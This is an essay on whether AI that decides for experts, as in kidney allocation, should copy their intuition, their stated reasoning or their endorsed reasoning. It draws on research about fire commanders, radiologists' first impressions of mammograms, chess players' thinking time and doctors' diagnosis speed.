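# Should AI Copy Expert Intuition or Expert Deliberation in High-Stakes Decisions?

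## The question and its terms

A transplant physician has one donor kidney and several patients who could use it. The physician can pick the patient or leave the choice to an AI system meant to choose as the physician would. That goal is ambiguous, because experienced people often decide by a quick judgment whose grounds they cannot name, and the reasons they give later may not describe how they decided. The system's makers therefore have to decide whether it should copy the quick judgment, the careful reasoning, or neither. The same choice comes up in firefighting, in the courts, and in most work where mistakes do serious harm and other people want to know the reasons for a decision.

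The kidney case combines a real practice with a hypothetical AI. In the United States, an algorithm ranks the eligible patients for each kidney from a deceased donor, but a transplant center may decline the kidney for the patient at the top and accept it for someone further down. King, Husain and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* that 6,971 of the 9,216 locally placed kidneys in 2019 (76%) went to a patient who ranked below someone else at the same center. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital that requires its physicians to let an AI allocate kidneys on their behalf, and ask what sort of AI the physicians would want.

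### One decision, described four ways

Suppose the physician reads the donor's file and feels, before comparing any patients, that the kidney should go to the one who ranks third. This feeling is an intuition. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe intuitive judgments as ones that come to mind on their own, without awareness of the cues behind them. A cue is any feature of the situation that carries information about what is happening or will happen, such as a lab value or how a patient has declined since spring. Transplant surgeons do describe their decisions this way. Jenkins, Hardman and colleagues (2026), in *It's not necessarily science based*, interviewed 19 surgeons and coordinators from all six British centers that transplant hearts and lungs into adults. One surgeon attributed part of the decision to "gut instinct and experience", and many of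 the group found it hard to explain how they had learned to decide.

If the physician has an hour to spare, they can deliberate by writing down the candidates, estimating how long the kidney would last in each, looking up how long each has waited, and weighing these factors against each other. They may change their mind along the way. Deliberation is slow and takes effort, and the physician is aware of each step while taking it.

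The next morning a colleague asks why the third patient got the kidney, and the physician cites donor age, tissue match and expected survival. If the physician put this account together after the decision, it is reconstructed deliberation. It might not match how the decision came about, even if the physician isn't lying. *Decision-making Among Hepatitis C Virus-negative Transplant Candidates Offered Organs from Donors*, a 2022 study, found that some patients did something similar. They decided almost at once whether to accept such an organ, then turned to other kinds of reasoning to support the decision.

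Official records of reasons have a related weakness. King and colleagues looked most closely at 11 centers, including cases where a center declined a kidney for one patient and later transplanted it into another. Staff cited donor age or organ quality for 65% of those declined offers. The reason may still be true, since an older kidney may suit one patient and not another. But "organ quality" doesn't explain why the kidney was good enough for the second patient, which an AI would need to learn.

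Endorsed reasoning, finally, is the way the physician thinks they ought to decide, given enough time and information. It can differ from both their gut feeling and the explanation they give afterward. A surgeon told Jenkins and colleagues about accepting an organ from a donor with asthma and seeing the recipient do very badly. For a long time the surgeon was warier of donors with asthma, despite knowing that the data gave little reason to be. A coordinator in the same study described surgeons who turn down an offer within three seconds of picking up the phone, depending on their mood and how they slept. An AI that learned from those calls would learn the effects of mood and poor sleep along with the surgeons' expertise, and few surgeons would want it to reproduce those effects.

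### System 1 and System 2

Psychologists often sort thinking into two systems. Kahneman and Klein describe System 1 as automatic, involuntary and almost effortless, and System 2 as controlled, effortful and dependent on limited attention. Evans and Stanovich (2013) prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes. In their account, Type 1 processes rapidly produce a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 processes intervene. The defining features of Type 2 processes are that they support hypothetical thinking and rely heavily on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

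The vocabulary is useful, though it suggests a cleaner split than the evidence supports. Speed, effort, awareness and control do not always occur together. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay reviewing the research, describes a person who is conscious of making a choice but not of the stimulus that influenced it. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber go further and deny that intuition and reasoning are two kinds of mechanism. In their theory, summarized in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), reasoning is itself intuition applied to reasons, and people do it mainly to justify themselves and to convince others. If they are right, producing accounts like the physician's morning-after one is a large part of what reasoning is for, rather than a malfunction.

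Skilled decisions also mix the two. In the 1980s Klein and his co-workers studied fire commanders, expecting them to narrow their analysis to two options. The commanders usually came up with only one. They recognized the kind of fire, thought of a plan, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If they found a flaw, they altered the plan, or moved to the next one if they couldn't easily fix it. Thinking of the plan is System 1, and testing it in imagination is System 2. A physician might work the same way, thinking of a patient, imagining the operation and the years after it, and moving to another patient if they find an objection. Someone who copied only that physician's intuition would leave out the testing.

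### What cognitive alignment asks for

Keswani and colleagues use the term cognitive alignment for AI that reasons as its users "would given sufficient time and information" and can faithfully convey that reasoning. A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the decision, not merely a plausible one.

They compare AIs of roughly equal accuracy, and they allow that much higher accuracy could be reason enough to prefer a system. They argue that cognitively aligned AI may be the only kind that some people, organizations or governments will trust to act in their place, not that it is always best when stakes are high. They base this partly on a survey of 150 Americans. They think existing methods fall short on both demands. For many current models, nobody can verify that the explanations match what the models compute. When engineers can read a model's workings, those workings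 often look nothing like a person's reasoning.

The wording of the definition leans toward endorsed reasoning. It specifies "sufficient time and information", which a physician seldom has in the middle of the night, and in the kidney scenario the attractive AI is the one that decides as the physician would "whilst calm and rested". Keswani and colleagues also discuss a hiring manager who says that a range of educational backgrounds matters but favors graduates of elite universities. A machine-learning engineer would normally trust the manager's choices over what the manager says. Keswani and colleagues want the system to reflect reasoning that users endorse, "not just patterns they exhibit", and they suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision.

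Still, the proposal keeps the actual decision process as a target. It would measure how well an AI matches its user by tracking eye movements and recording which facts the user looks up first, and these methods capture what people do rather than what they would approve of. The proposal also acknowledges that users may not know at the outset how they want to decide. It therefore has two targets, the process an expert uses and the process the expert would approve of, and these differ when the expert is tired or biased.

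### Four things an AI could copy

The least demanding option is to copy decisions. The AI picks the patients that the physician would pick, by whatever means.

An AI could also copy the physician's cues and their weights, meaning the features the physician looks at and how much each one counts. Copying the cues alone is not enough. Loss, Drewitz and colleagues (2013), in *Accept or refuse?*, interviewed 14 surgeons, one from each German center that did more than five pancreas transplants a year. The surgeons agreed on the main criteria, including donor age, lab results and time in intensive care, but they disagreed on how to judge them and had no clear cut-offs. An AI that copied only the shared criteria would therefore resemble each surgeon only a little.

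Copying the actual process means going through the same steps in the same order, not just getting the same answers. Suppose the physician compares patients two at a time. If the transplant would give one of them at least five more years of life than it would give the other, that patient gets the kidney. Otherwise, it goes to whoever has waited longer. An engineer who sees only the choices might instead fit a linear score that gives each patient one point for each year of life gained and one for each year waited, with the kidney going to the patient with the higher total.

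| | Patient A | Patient B | Physician's rule | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | gains 12 years, waited 2 | gains 6 years, waited 5 | A | A (14 to 11) |
| Pair 2 | gains 10 years, waited 2 | gains 8 years, waited 6 | B | B (14 to 12) |
| Pair 3 | gains 14 years, waited 1 | gains 8 years, waited 9 | A | B (17 to 15) |

The AI and the physician make the same choices on the first two pairs but differ on the third, where one patient has waited eight years longer. The example is plausible, since many of the people interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) described threshold rules of this general kind for allocating kidneys, and a linear score cannot represent such rules.

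The remaining option is to copy endorsed reasoning. After seeing the third pair, the physician might decide that a nine-year wait should count even here, and that the five-year rule was a shortcut they would not defend. An AI built on endorsed reasoning would then give the kidney to patient B, which matches the linear score but departs from what the physician has been doing for years.

### The argument in four premises

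With these terms in place, the trouble with asking an AI to reason like an expert can be set out as an argument.

1. Some of the best expert judgments come from recognition: the situation matches something in the expert's memory, and the answer comes with it.
2. Experts cannot fully put this recognition into words.
3. The reasons that experts give for their decisions are partly reconstructed afterwards.
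4. A cognitively aligned AI must both reason as the expert does and report that reasoning truthfully.

The premises seem to lead to a dilemma. An AI that copies the expert's intuition cannot explain itself, so it fails the second half of premise 4. If it copies the expert's stated deliberation instead, it fails the first half, because it is copying reasoning the expert did not use.

The conclusion that an AI copying expert intuition could not explain itself needs an assumption that is not on the list. It assumes that a machine which copies a person's recognition also copies the person's inability to describe it. Engineers can inspect the inside of a model in a way that physicians cannot inspect their own minds, though how much engineers learn by doing so is an empirical question. If an AI instead actually runs on the physician's stated reasons, it can be entirely truthful about how it decides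 but wrong about how the physician does.

Few researchers would reject premise 1 as stated. Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting faulty intuitions, and Klein, who spent much of his studying good ones, both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's formula that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Researchers disagree about which fields and conditions produce skilled intuition. Kidney allocation is hard to classify because it involves two questions. The first is how long a given kind of kidney tends to last, which a physician can learn from past patients. The second is whether a long wait should outweigh a longer life. No later event will show that the physician answered that correctly, and it is unclear what there would be to recognize.

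Premise 2 goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026) summarizes his view as the claim that human knowing often exceeds what people can explicitly state. Kahneman and Klein accept that experts often cannot explain their intuitions, but they think the cues behind a skilled intuition must be specifiable in principle, even if the expert does not know what they are. Their example is a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses could not describe how, but interviewers took them through particular cases and drew out a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. This is evidence against a strong reading of premise 2, on which nobody could ever state what the expert recognizes. It is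 compatible with a weaker reading, on which experts cannot state it unaided, and a list of cues may still fall short of the skill.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and that their explanations are mostly inferences after the fact. Kahneman and Klein cite them in warning researchers not to expect accurate explanations from decision makers. But *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people were often highly accurate about how they had chosen between homes or movies, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. These were lay people who were shown the relevant features, a very different situation from that of a nurse who senses that an infant is ill. Keswani and colleagues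 concede that people cannot always explain their reasoning accurately, but maintain that asking them still yields better information than many other methods.

Some critics consider premise 4 unnecessary because they think trust in an AI should depend on how well it performs. Others could accept the demand for truthful reporting but question the words "as the expert does". If the AI should copy the reasoning that experts endorse, premise 3 is much weaker, because a reason that played no part in a physician's past decision may still be the one the physician wants followed in future. But the AI would then be following a standard that the expert believes in and may never have met, rather than copying the expert's practice. Whether that standard would lead to better choices than the expert's trained intuition is a separate question.

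## When expert intuition can be trusted

Copying an expert's intuition makes sense only if the intuition is good, and experts differ enormously in how good theirs is. Simon's view that intuition is recognition helps explain why. He drew on chess research, in which he and William Chase estimated that a master recognizes 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. A master can glance at a board and see a promising move that a mediocre player may never consider.

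Kahneman and Klein compare expert intuition to the way a small child recognizes a dog. The child is quick and usually right, but can't list the features that identify a dog. Intuition is ordinary recognition from memory, with no step that checks the answer. If the expert's experience was thin or misleading, a wrong answer comes to mind just as easily as a right one.

### How a fire commander decides

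Klein developed his recognition-primed decision model from a study of fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan and tested it in their imagination. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 moments when an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of the 156 moments, and many did not feel that they had made a decision.

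One of the incidents was the rescue of a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semiconscious, from the metal supports of a sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs.

The commander recognized a rescue in which the victim needed firm support before anything else. The standard equipment for that is a Kingsley harness, which snaps on from the front. The commander pictured using it. The woman was face down, so the crew would have to turn her over, which would endanger her and them. Fastening the harness from behind would badly strain her back. The commander dropped the idea and thought of a Howd strap, another standard piece of gear, but it had the same drawback. The commander couldn't think of another way to use the strap that was simple enough to talk the crew through. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip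 themselves to their ladders. It fastens from behind with a single buckle. The commander called for it less than a minute after arriving.

In the model, recognizing the kind of situation brings to mind typical responses and expectations about what will happen next. The expert then tries out the responses in imagination, one at a time.

In the overpass rescue, the commander's decision depended mostly on the imagined trial, which is the deliberate part. The commander's first intuition was to use the harness, and tests the next day confirmed that it would have strained the woman's back. An AI trained to copy that first intuition would have chosen badly.

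The rescue also shows that someone who takes the first option that seems to work can easily miss a better one. Ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats, but the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler, but the commander thought of it only afterward.

The expectations are as useful as the responses. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the main fire, at the back. The water did less than it should have, and the house was getting intensely hot but was oddly quiet. The officer didn't know what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues suggest that heat, sound and the effect of water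 normally go together, and that the officer reacted when they didn't.

Recognition often failed in one incident, a fire at an oil pumping station. A tank had ruptured, and the burning oil formed a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The local officers had never seen anything like it. They recognized a familiar situation at 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. "Our heads were like stone," one commander recalled. The fire took a week to contain, and the officers succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

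None of this establishes how often commanders are right, because Klein and colleagues studied how officers decide and did not score the decisions. The officers also had a say in which incidents they described, which could favor successes, though five of the incidents had disappointing outcomes and the interviewers found errors of judgment in some. Nobody counted the hunches that turned out to be wrong. Cases where a commander pulled a crew out of a building that then stayed standing may have gone unreported because they don't make dramatic stories.

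### The case against intuition

Kahneman's formative experience was the opposite of Klein's. In the 1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After each assessment, he felt that he knew the candidate and could predict how they would do in training and later in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He knew this but felt just as sure about the next candidate, and he named the experience the illusion of validity.

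His later research with Amos Tversky, which founded the field of heuristics and biases, traced many intuitions to mental shortcuts. Suppose you have to guess the grade point average of Julie, who is about to graduate and could read fluently at age four. Most people immediately think of an average about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only loosely related to grades at graduation, so a sensible guess would be much closer to a typical student's average. Without noticing, people answer an easier question (how precocious was Julie?) instead of the hard one.

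Training does not reliably prevent such errors. In Tversky and Kahneman's first study, experienced researchers and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose badly when they used intuition to decide how many participants an experiment needed. They knew the rules that would have given them a better answer.

Kahneman and Klein then spent several years comparing their views, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. Each had formed his general view of experts from a different group of them. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already explained a wider split in the research in much the same way. Psychologists who thought poorly of experts had mainly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who admired experts had mainly studied people in fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

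### Two conditions

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires a high-validity environment, meaning one with stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

An environment can have high validity and still involve a lot of uncertainty. Good poker players lose many hands, but some bets reliably pay off over time, and players can learn to spot them. Kahneman and Klein call an environment "zero-validity" when its outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Their example is the future price of an individual stock, because if public information could predict the price, traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. A trader may still do well for a decade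 by luck, and will probably mistake that luck for skill.

In some environments, experts learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls these environments wicked. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on the ward were about to come down with typhoid. To confirm each hunch, the physician felt the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing. The predictions came true because the physician was spreading the disease. This feedback was fairly quick and very clear, but feedback also has to be independent of what the expert did about the hunch. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), an essay on Hogarth's work, explains that he more broadly counts an environment as wicked if feedback is biased or absent, and as kind if it is accurate and reliable. His example of a kind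 environment is the meteorologist's.

Experts can't tell from how an intuition feels which sort of environment trained them, because skilled intuitions and shortcuts both come to mind as a single answer that seems right. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence tends to depend on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, so flimsy and repetitive evidence can make people very sure of themselves. They advise people judging an intuition, including their own, to ignore the confidence and look at the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

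Kahneman and Klein accept that good experts notice when a situation is unusual, as the officer in the burning house did, and that some physicians quickly sense when a patient fits no familiar diagnosis. This skill at reading situations does not extend to knowing where their hunches come from. People in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as weather forecasters and engineers, also seem to know the limits of their competence better than most.

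### Professions and tasks

Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. The features that separated the groups included predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback, which are close to the conditions Kahneman and Klein set. Shanteau also thought experts do better when what they are judging doesn't change. Firefighters lack this advantage, since a fire changes by the minute. Either fire commanders judge well without it, or their judgment is less reliable than a livestock judge's. We can't tell which from the interviews, because they didn't score the commanders' decisions.

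Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at picking up signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. A financial analyst can be good at judging a company's commercial prospects but have no skill in judging whether its stock is underpriced. In Kahneman's view, this unevenness leads to overconfidence, because professionals get frequent, encouraging feedback on their short-term judgments and carry the confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. For someone building an AI, asking whether a person has good intuitions is therefore too coarse, because the answer can differ between two judgments that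 the same physician makes about the same patient.

In field studies, researchers usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler warn that a reputation or a sophisticated way of reasoning need not go with good results, and they define expertise partly by superior performance that the person can reproduce. Kahneman and Klein accept peer judgment if there is evidence that it tracks success. Firefighters who call a captain an expert, for example, may mean that a fire would have spread further under someone else. This is a reasonable standard, but it shows only that the captain is better than other captains. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that clinicians can do better than novices and still do worse than a simple formula.

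Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein cite baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed but often ignored important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. Their feedback may have been too slow, since a young prospect can take years to succeed or fail. People may also sometimes fail to learn even when they have the chance, so it is worth checking an expert's record even where both conditions seem to hold.

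### Half a second with a mammogram

Breast screening allows an unusually strict test of intuition, because biopsies and later scans show who was right. Radiologists sometimes report that an image looks bad the moment it appears. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments on this impression with 49 specialists, each of whom read at least 3,000 cases a year. They saw a mammogram for half a second, long enough for perhaps two glances, before a blank outline or a patch of noise replaced it. They then rated how likely the image was to be abnormal and, in three of the experiments, clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality. Half of the original cases had cancer, and the researchers left out the obvious ones.

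A member of the team told WBUR (2016), a Boston radio station, that the radiologists were right about 75% of the time. The papers report accuracy as *d*′, which is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the share of cancer cases a reader flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy cases they flag, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of zero. For images of a single breast, the radiologists scored 1.16, which is what a reader would score by flagging 72% of the cancers and 28% of the healthy breasts.

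The radiologists had almost no idea where the cancer was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed in the right region, compared with 18% expected by chance. They also did better than chance at identifying cancer cases from small patches of breast tissue that excluded the tumor, and from the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one, though *d*′ fell to about 0.4 for the patches and 0.6 for the healthy breast. The general texture of the tissue seems to contain some sign of the disease. Neither breast density nor a difference between the two breasts explains the effect.

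The signal may even appear before the tumor does. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 radiologists glimpsed mammograms that had passed as normal from women who later developed breast cancer, along with mammograms from women who stayed healthy. They told the two groups apart at a rate above chance.

People without medical training score at chance in half a second, so radiologists must have learned to see the cues they use, presumably from the thousands of images they read each year. This strongly supports Simon's account. It also fits Kahneman and Klein's claim that the cues behind a skilled intuition can be discovered, even if the expert can't name them. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, a 2023 study, made some progress toward finding these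 cues by using a computer's measurements of the whole image to predict how radiologists would react.

A glimpse is a poor way to find cancer, though. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, cite earlier work in which radiologists scored a *d*′ of about 1 after a quarter of a second and 1.9 when they could look freely. For a reader with equal rates of misses and false alarms, those scores correspond to 69% and 83% correct. In their own experiment, Raat and colleagues let one group of radiologists look for as long as they liked but told them to go by their gut feeling and not search the image. This group did no better overall than a group who saw each image for half a second. The benefit of looking freely therefore seems to come from searching the image rather than from the extra time by itself.

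Real screening is also much harder than the laboratory version, because only about 3 women in 1,000 have cancer. Among 1,000 women, a reader who flags 72% of cancers and 28% of healthy breasts would flag about 2 of the 3 with cancer, along with 279 of the 997 without it. Under normal conditions, American radiologists call back about 100 women in 1,000, and most of those are false alarms.

*Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether individual radiologists can rely on their first impressions. In the study, 39 readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart, after seeing each image for half a second. Given one image with cancer and one normal image, the average reader rated the one with cancer higher about 73% of the time. The best reader did so 87% of the time, and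 the worst did no better than chance. Overall accuracy was similar in both rounds, but readers often rated the same image differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the typical reader's two sets of ratings agreed at 0.52, and only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, the usual minimum for a reliable measure.

However, when the researchers averaged all 39 readers' ratings of each image, the agreement between the two rounds was 0.96. The images evidently contain a signal, but each reader's ratings also contain a lot of noise. An AI that faithfully copied one radiologist's first impressions would copy that noise too.

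The impressions were also better at flagging cancer than at ruling it out. Of the 20 images that a reader found most suspicious, 11 on average showed cancer and 2 were normal. Of the 20 that looked least suspicious, 5 showed cancer and 4 were normal. So a strong feeling that something is wrong deserves attention, but a feeling that all is well offers little reassurance. Half a second may be too short to catch small tumors, and the median tumor in this set was 10 millimeters. The difference also fits how radiologists learn. When they call a woman back, a biopsy may soon show whether they were right, but when they send her home, they may hear nothing for years, if ever.

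Gandomkar and colleagues found weak evidence that feedback matters. Readers' performance after a glimpse of a mammogram was weakly correlated with how many screening cases they read per week and how many biopsies they had performed in the past year, but not with how many years they had been reading mammograms. The researchers tested more than a dozen characteristics, so one or two weak correlations could be due to chance, but these are the ones we would expect from the second condition.

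### Four decisions

Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building shows early signs that it is about to collapse, and the interviews with fire officers contain some. At a plastics factory, a commander went up to check a report that the roof felt spongy. Inexperienced firefighters think every roof feels spongy, but the commander had walked on enough roofs to know that this one really was, and ordered everyone off. The second condition, enough chances to learn the signs, is harder to meet because few commanders see many collapses. They partly make up for this by talking about fires and imagining them. Their intuition deserves trust in the kinds of building they know, especially when they sense that they should get out, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed collapse. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding, where commanders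 have had no chance to learn the danger signs.

A scan meets the first condition, as the mammogram experiments show, and half of the second. The radiologist's first impression contains information, and *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) found that it adds to what people or machines get from a detailed inspection. The impression is useful as a prompt to look harder, but it doesn't replace the search or justify stopping early.

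In a bail decision, a judge has to predict whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble if released. A defendant's history probably helps predict this, so the environment may have some validity. But the feedback is terrible, because if the judge detains someone, nobody will ever find out whether that person would have come back. Over thirty years, a strict judge could detain every defendant who looks dangerous and never discover that any of those detentions was a mistake. Like the typhoid physician, the judge acts on a hunch in a way that prevents a fair test of it. Shanteau's list also counts against judges, although it rates the whole profession rather than this one task. The judge must also decide how much risk justifies locking up someone who has not been convicted, and no amount of feedback could teach a judge the answer, because that part of the decision isn't a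 prediction.

Kahneman and Klein say that long-range political forecasts fail the first condition. They rely on a study the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, which found that political and economic experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history depends on accidents. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

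Tetlock's result by itself shows only that these experts lacked skill. Even that took about fifteen years to find out, and the answer was not obvious when he began. The two conditions are hard to apply in general because someone who has to decide today whether to trust an expert often doesn't know how predictable the environment is. If the only evidence of low validity is that experts do badly, low validity can't also explain why they do badly. Validity has to be measured separately, by checking whether anything, including a statistical formula, can predict the outcomes from the cues available. Researchers can do that for mammograms, where biopsies supply the answers. For a forecast about the world in twenty years, the answers come too late to help, and until they arrive there is no good reason to trust the forecaster's hunch or to build an AI that shares it.

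## What deliberation adds to expert judgment

When there is reason to doubt a hunch, the usual advice is to slow down and think it through. How well the evidence supports this advice depends on what it means. Following a set procedure for checking a first answer does seem to help experts, but only some of them and only with some problems. There is little evidence that experts improve when they are simply told to slow down, and most of the evidence is against the claim that slow decisions are more accurate than fast ones.

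### First moves and final moves

Chess is useful for comparing a first thought with a considered one, because computer programs play far better than any human and can score every move. Players also have a rating, called Elo, that tracks their results. Beginners are below 1000 and grandmasters are usually above 2500.

In 2012 Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes to find the best move in each of a series of positions while thinking aloud. They then compared the first move each player mentioned with the one the player finally chose. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report that both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836) ended up with better moves than they started with, especially in difficult positions. Overall, players stuck with their first move 45% of the time, but this depended heavily on the position:

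| Share of first moves kept | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players trusted their first idea much more than the weaker players did in easy positions, but not in hard ones. If an AI copied the stronger players' first ideas in hard positions, almost four out of five of its moves would be ones those players had rejected.

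The first move a player mentions is an imperfect measure of intuition. Players look over the position before naming a move, so some thinking has already gone into it. A player thinking aloud may also name a move just to consider it, without believing it is best.

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by asking 92 players to commit to a move within 15 seconds. The players then had 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. They chose their original move again only 37% of the time, yet Raab and colleagues concluded that the intuitive choices were no worse than the deliberate ones. This weakens the case for deliberation, though the experiment used only four positions, and some had several good moves. In an earlier study with the same positions,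 extra time improved the moves of most players but not those of the grandmasters, whose quick moves were already very good.

### What grandmasters lose in fast games

Some early studies of speed chess also suggested that the best players hardly need to deliberate. Burns found that the final standings in blitz tournaments, where a game lasts only minutes, accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in how the players ranked in slow chess. He concluded that differences in skill come mostly from fast thinking. But standings only rank players relative to each other, so they would stay the same if blitz made everyone play worse by the same amount.

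A better test is to compare the same players' moves at different speeds. Vidulich and Tsang did this with 20 grandmasters who played both slow and blitz games at a Dutch tournament in 1998 or 1999. The players had about three minutes per move in the slow games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games. A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best one available, in units roughly equal to the value of a pawn. The average difference was 0.20 pawns per move in slow games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

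Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. As players ran short of time near move 40, they moved faster and made more serious mistakes. Just after move 40, when they had another hour, they slowed down and played better. When they weren't short of time, their fast moves were better than their slow ones. The champions evidently knew which moves needed little thought, and played worse when they had to rush the others.

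Vidulich and Tsang take their results as evidence against the view that intuition is the primary basis of expertise. The results show that the best players in the world benefit from deliberation, but not that deliberation contributes more than recognition. A grandmaster who loses 0.38 pawns per move with seven seconds to think still recognizes a great deal. Like the fire commander who pictured each piece of rescue equipment in use, the players find candidate moves by intuition and test them by deliberation.

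### Why slow decisions are often worse

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analyzed more than 215,000 moves from professional games and found that the moves players spent longer on tended to be worse. They compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result can't be due to better players moving faster. In slow games, each additional minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of playing the best one.

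Longer thinking was still associated with worse moves after Sunde and colleagues accounted for how much computation a chess program needed, how far the best move stood out from the second best, and how much time the player had left. They used these controls to try to rule out the obvious explanation, that players take longer over harder moves. In LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university, he says that if objectively measurable difficulty is held constant, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions".

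These data can't show that thinking longer causes worse decisions, because the players decided how long to think and presumably thought longest when they were stuck. A position that is simple for a computer can still baffle a human. Sunde and colleagues suggest that long thinking times are a sign of difficulty that their measures missed.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues analyzed more than 12 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). For each position, they used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one. Players spent more time on positions where a deep search helped more, and stronger players matched their time to this benefit more closely. Slow moves are therefore a biased sample, drawn largely from the positions where people are most likely to go wrong.

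*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) examines chess games in which each player had three minutes in total. Players blundered more often on moves that took them longer, but less often when they had more time left on the clock, and this benefit was greatest for the stronger players. World champions made the most mistakes on their slowest moves, but these were small, whereas the few mistakes they made on their fastest moves included some very serious ones. Deliberation may have kept them from making serious mistakes in positions where they couldn't find the best move.

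### Telling doctors to slow down

Sherbino and colleagues (2012) and Norman and colleagues (2014) found that doctors who diagnosed cases quickly were right at least as often as doctors who took longer. This challenges the many writers on medical error who blame fast thinking and believe it lets in biases that slower thinking would catch. But the studies compared different doctors, and the fast ones may have been better at diagnosis.

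Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) compared each doctor's fast and slow diagnoses in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. They gave eight written cases to 117 doctors training in internal medicine at three hospitals in the Netherlands and the United States. The doctors took an average of 115 seconds when their diagnosis was correct and 129 seconds when it was wrong.

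This rules out the explanation that better doctors are faster, but not the explanation that easier cases take less time. A resident who recognizes pneumonia at once will probably finish quickly and be right, but when the symptoms don't fit anything they know, the same resident will probably take longer and may still be wrong. Staal and colleagues adjusted the times for the length of each case but not for its difficulty, and the residents themselves rated the cases they got right as less complex. As with the chess players, we don't know what would have happened if a resident had spent another minute on a case they got wrong.

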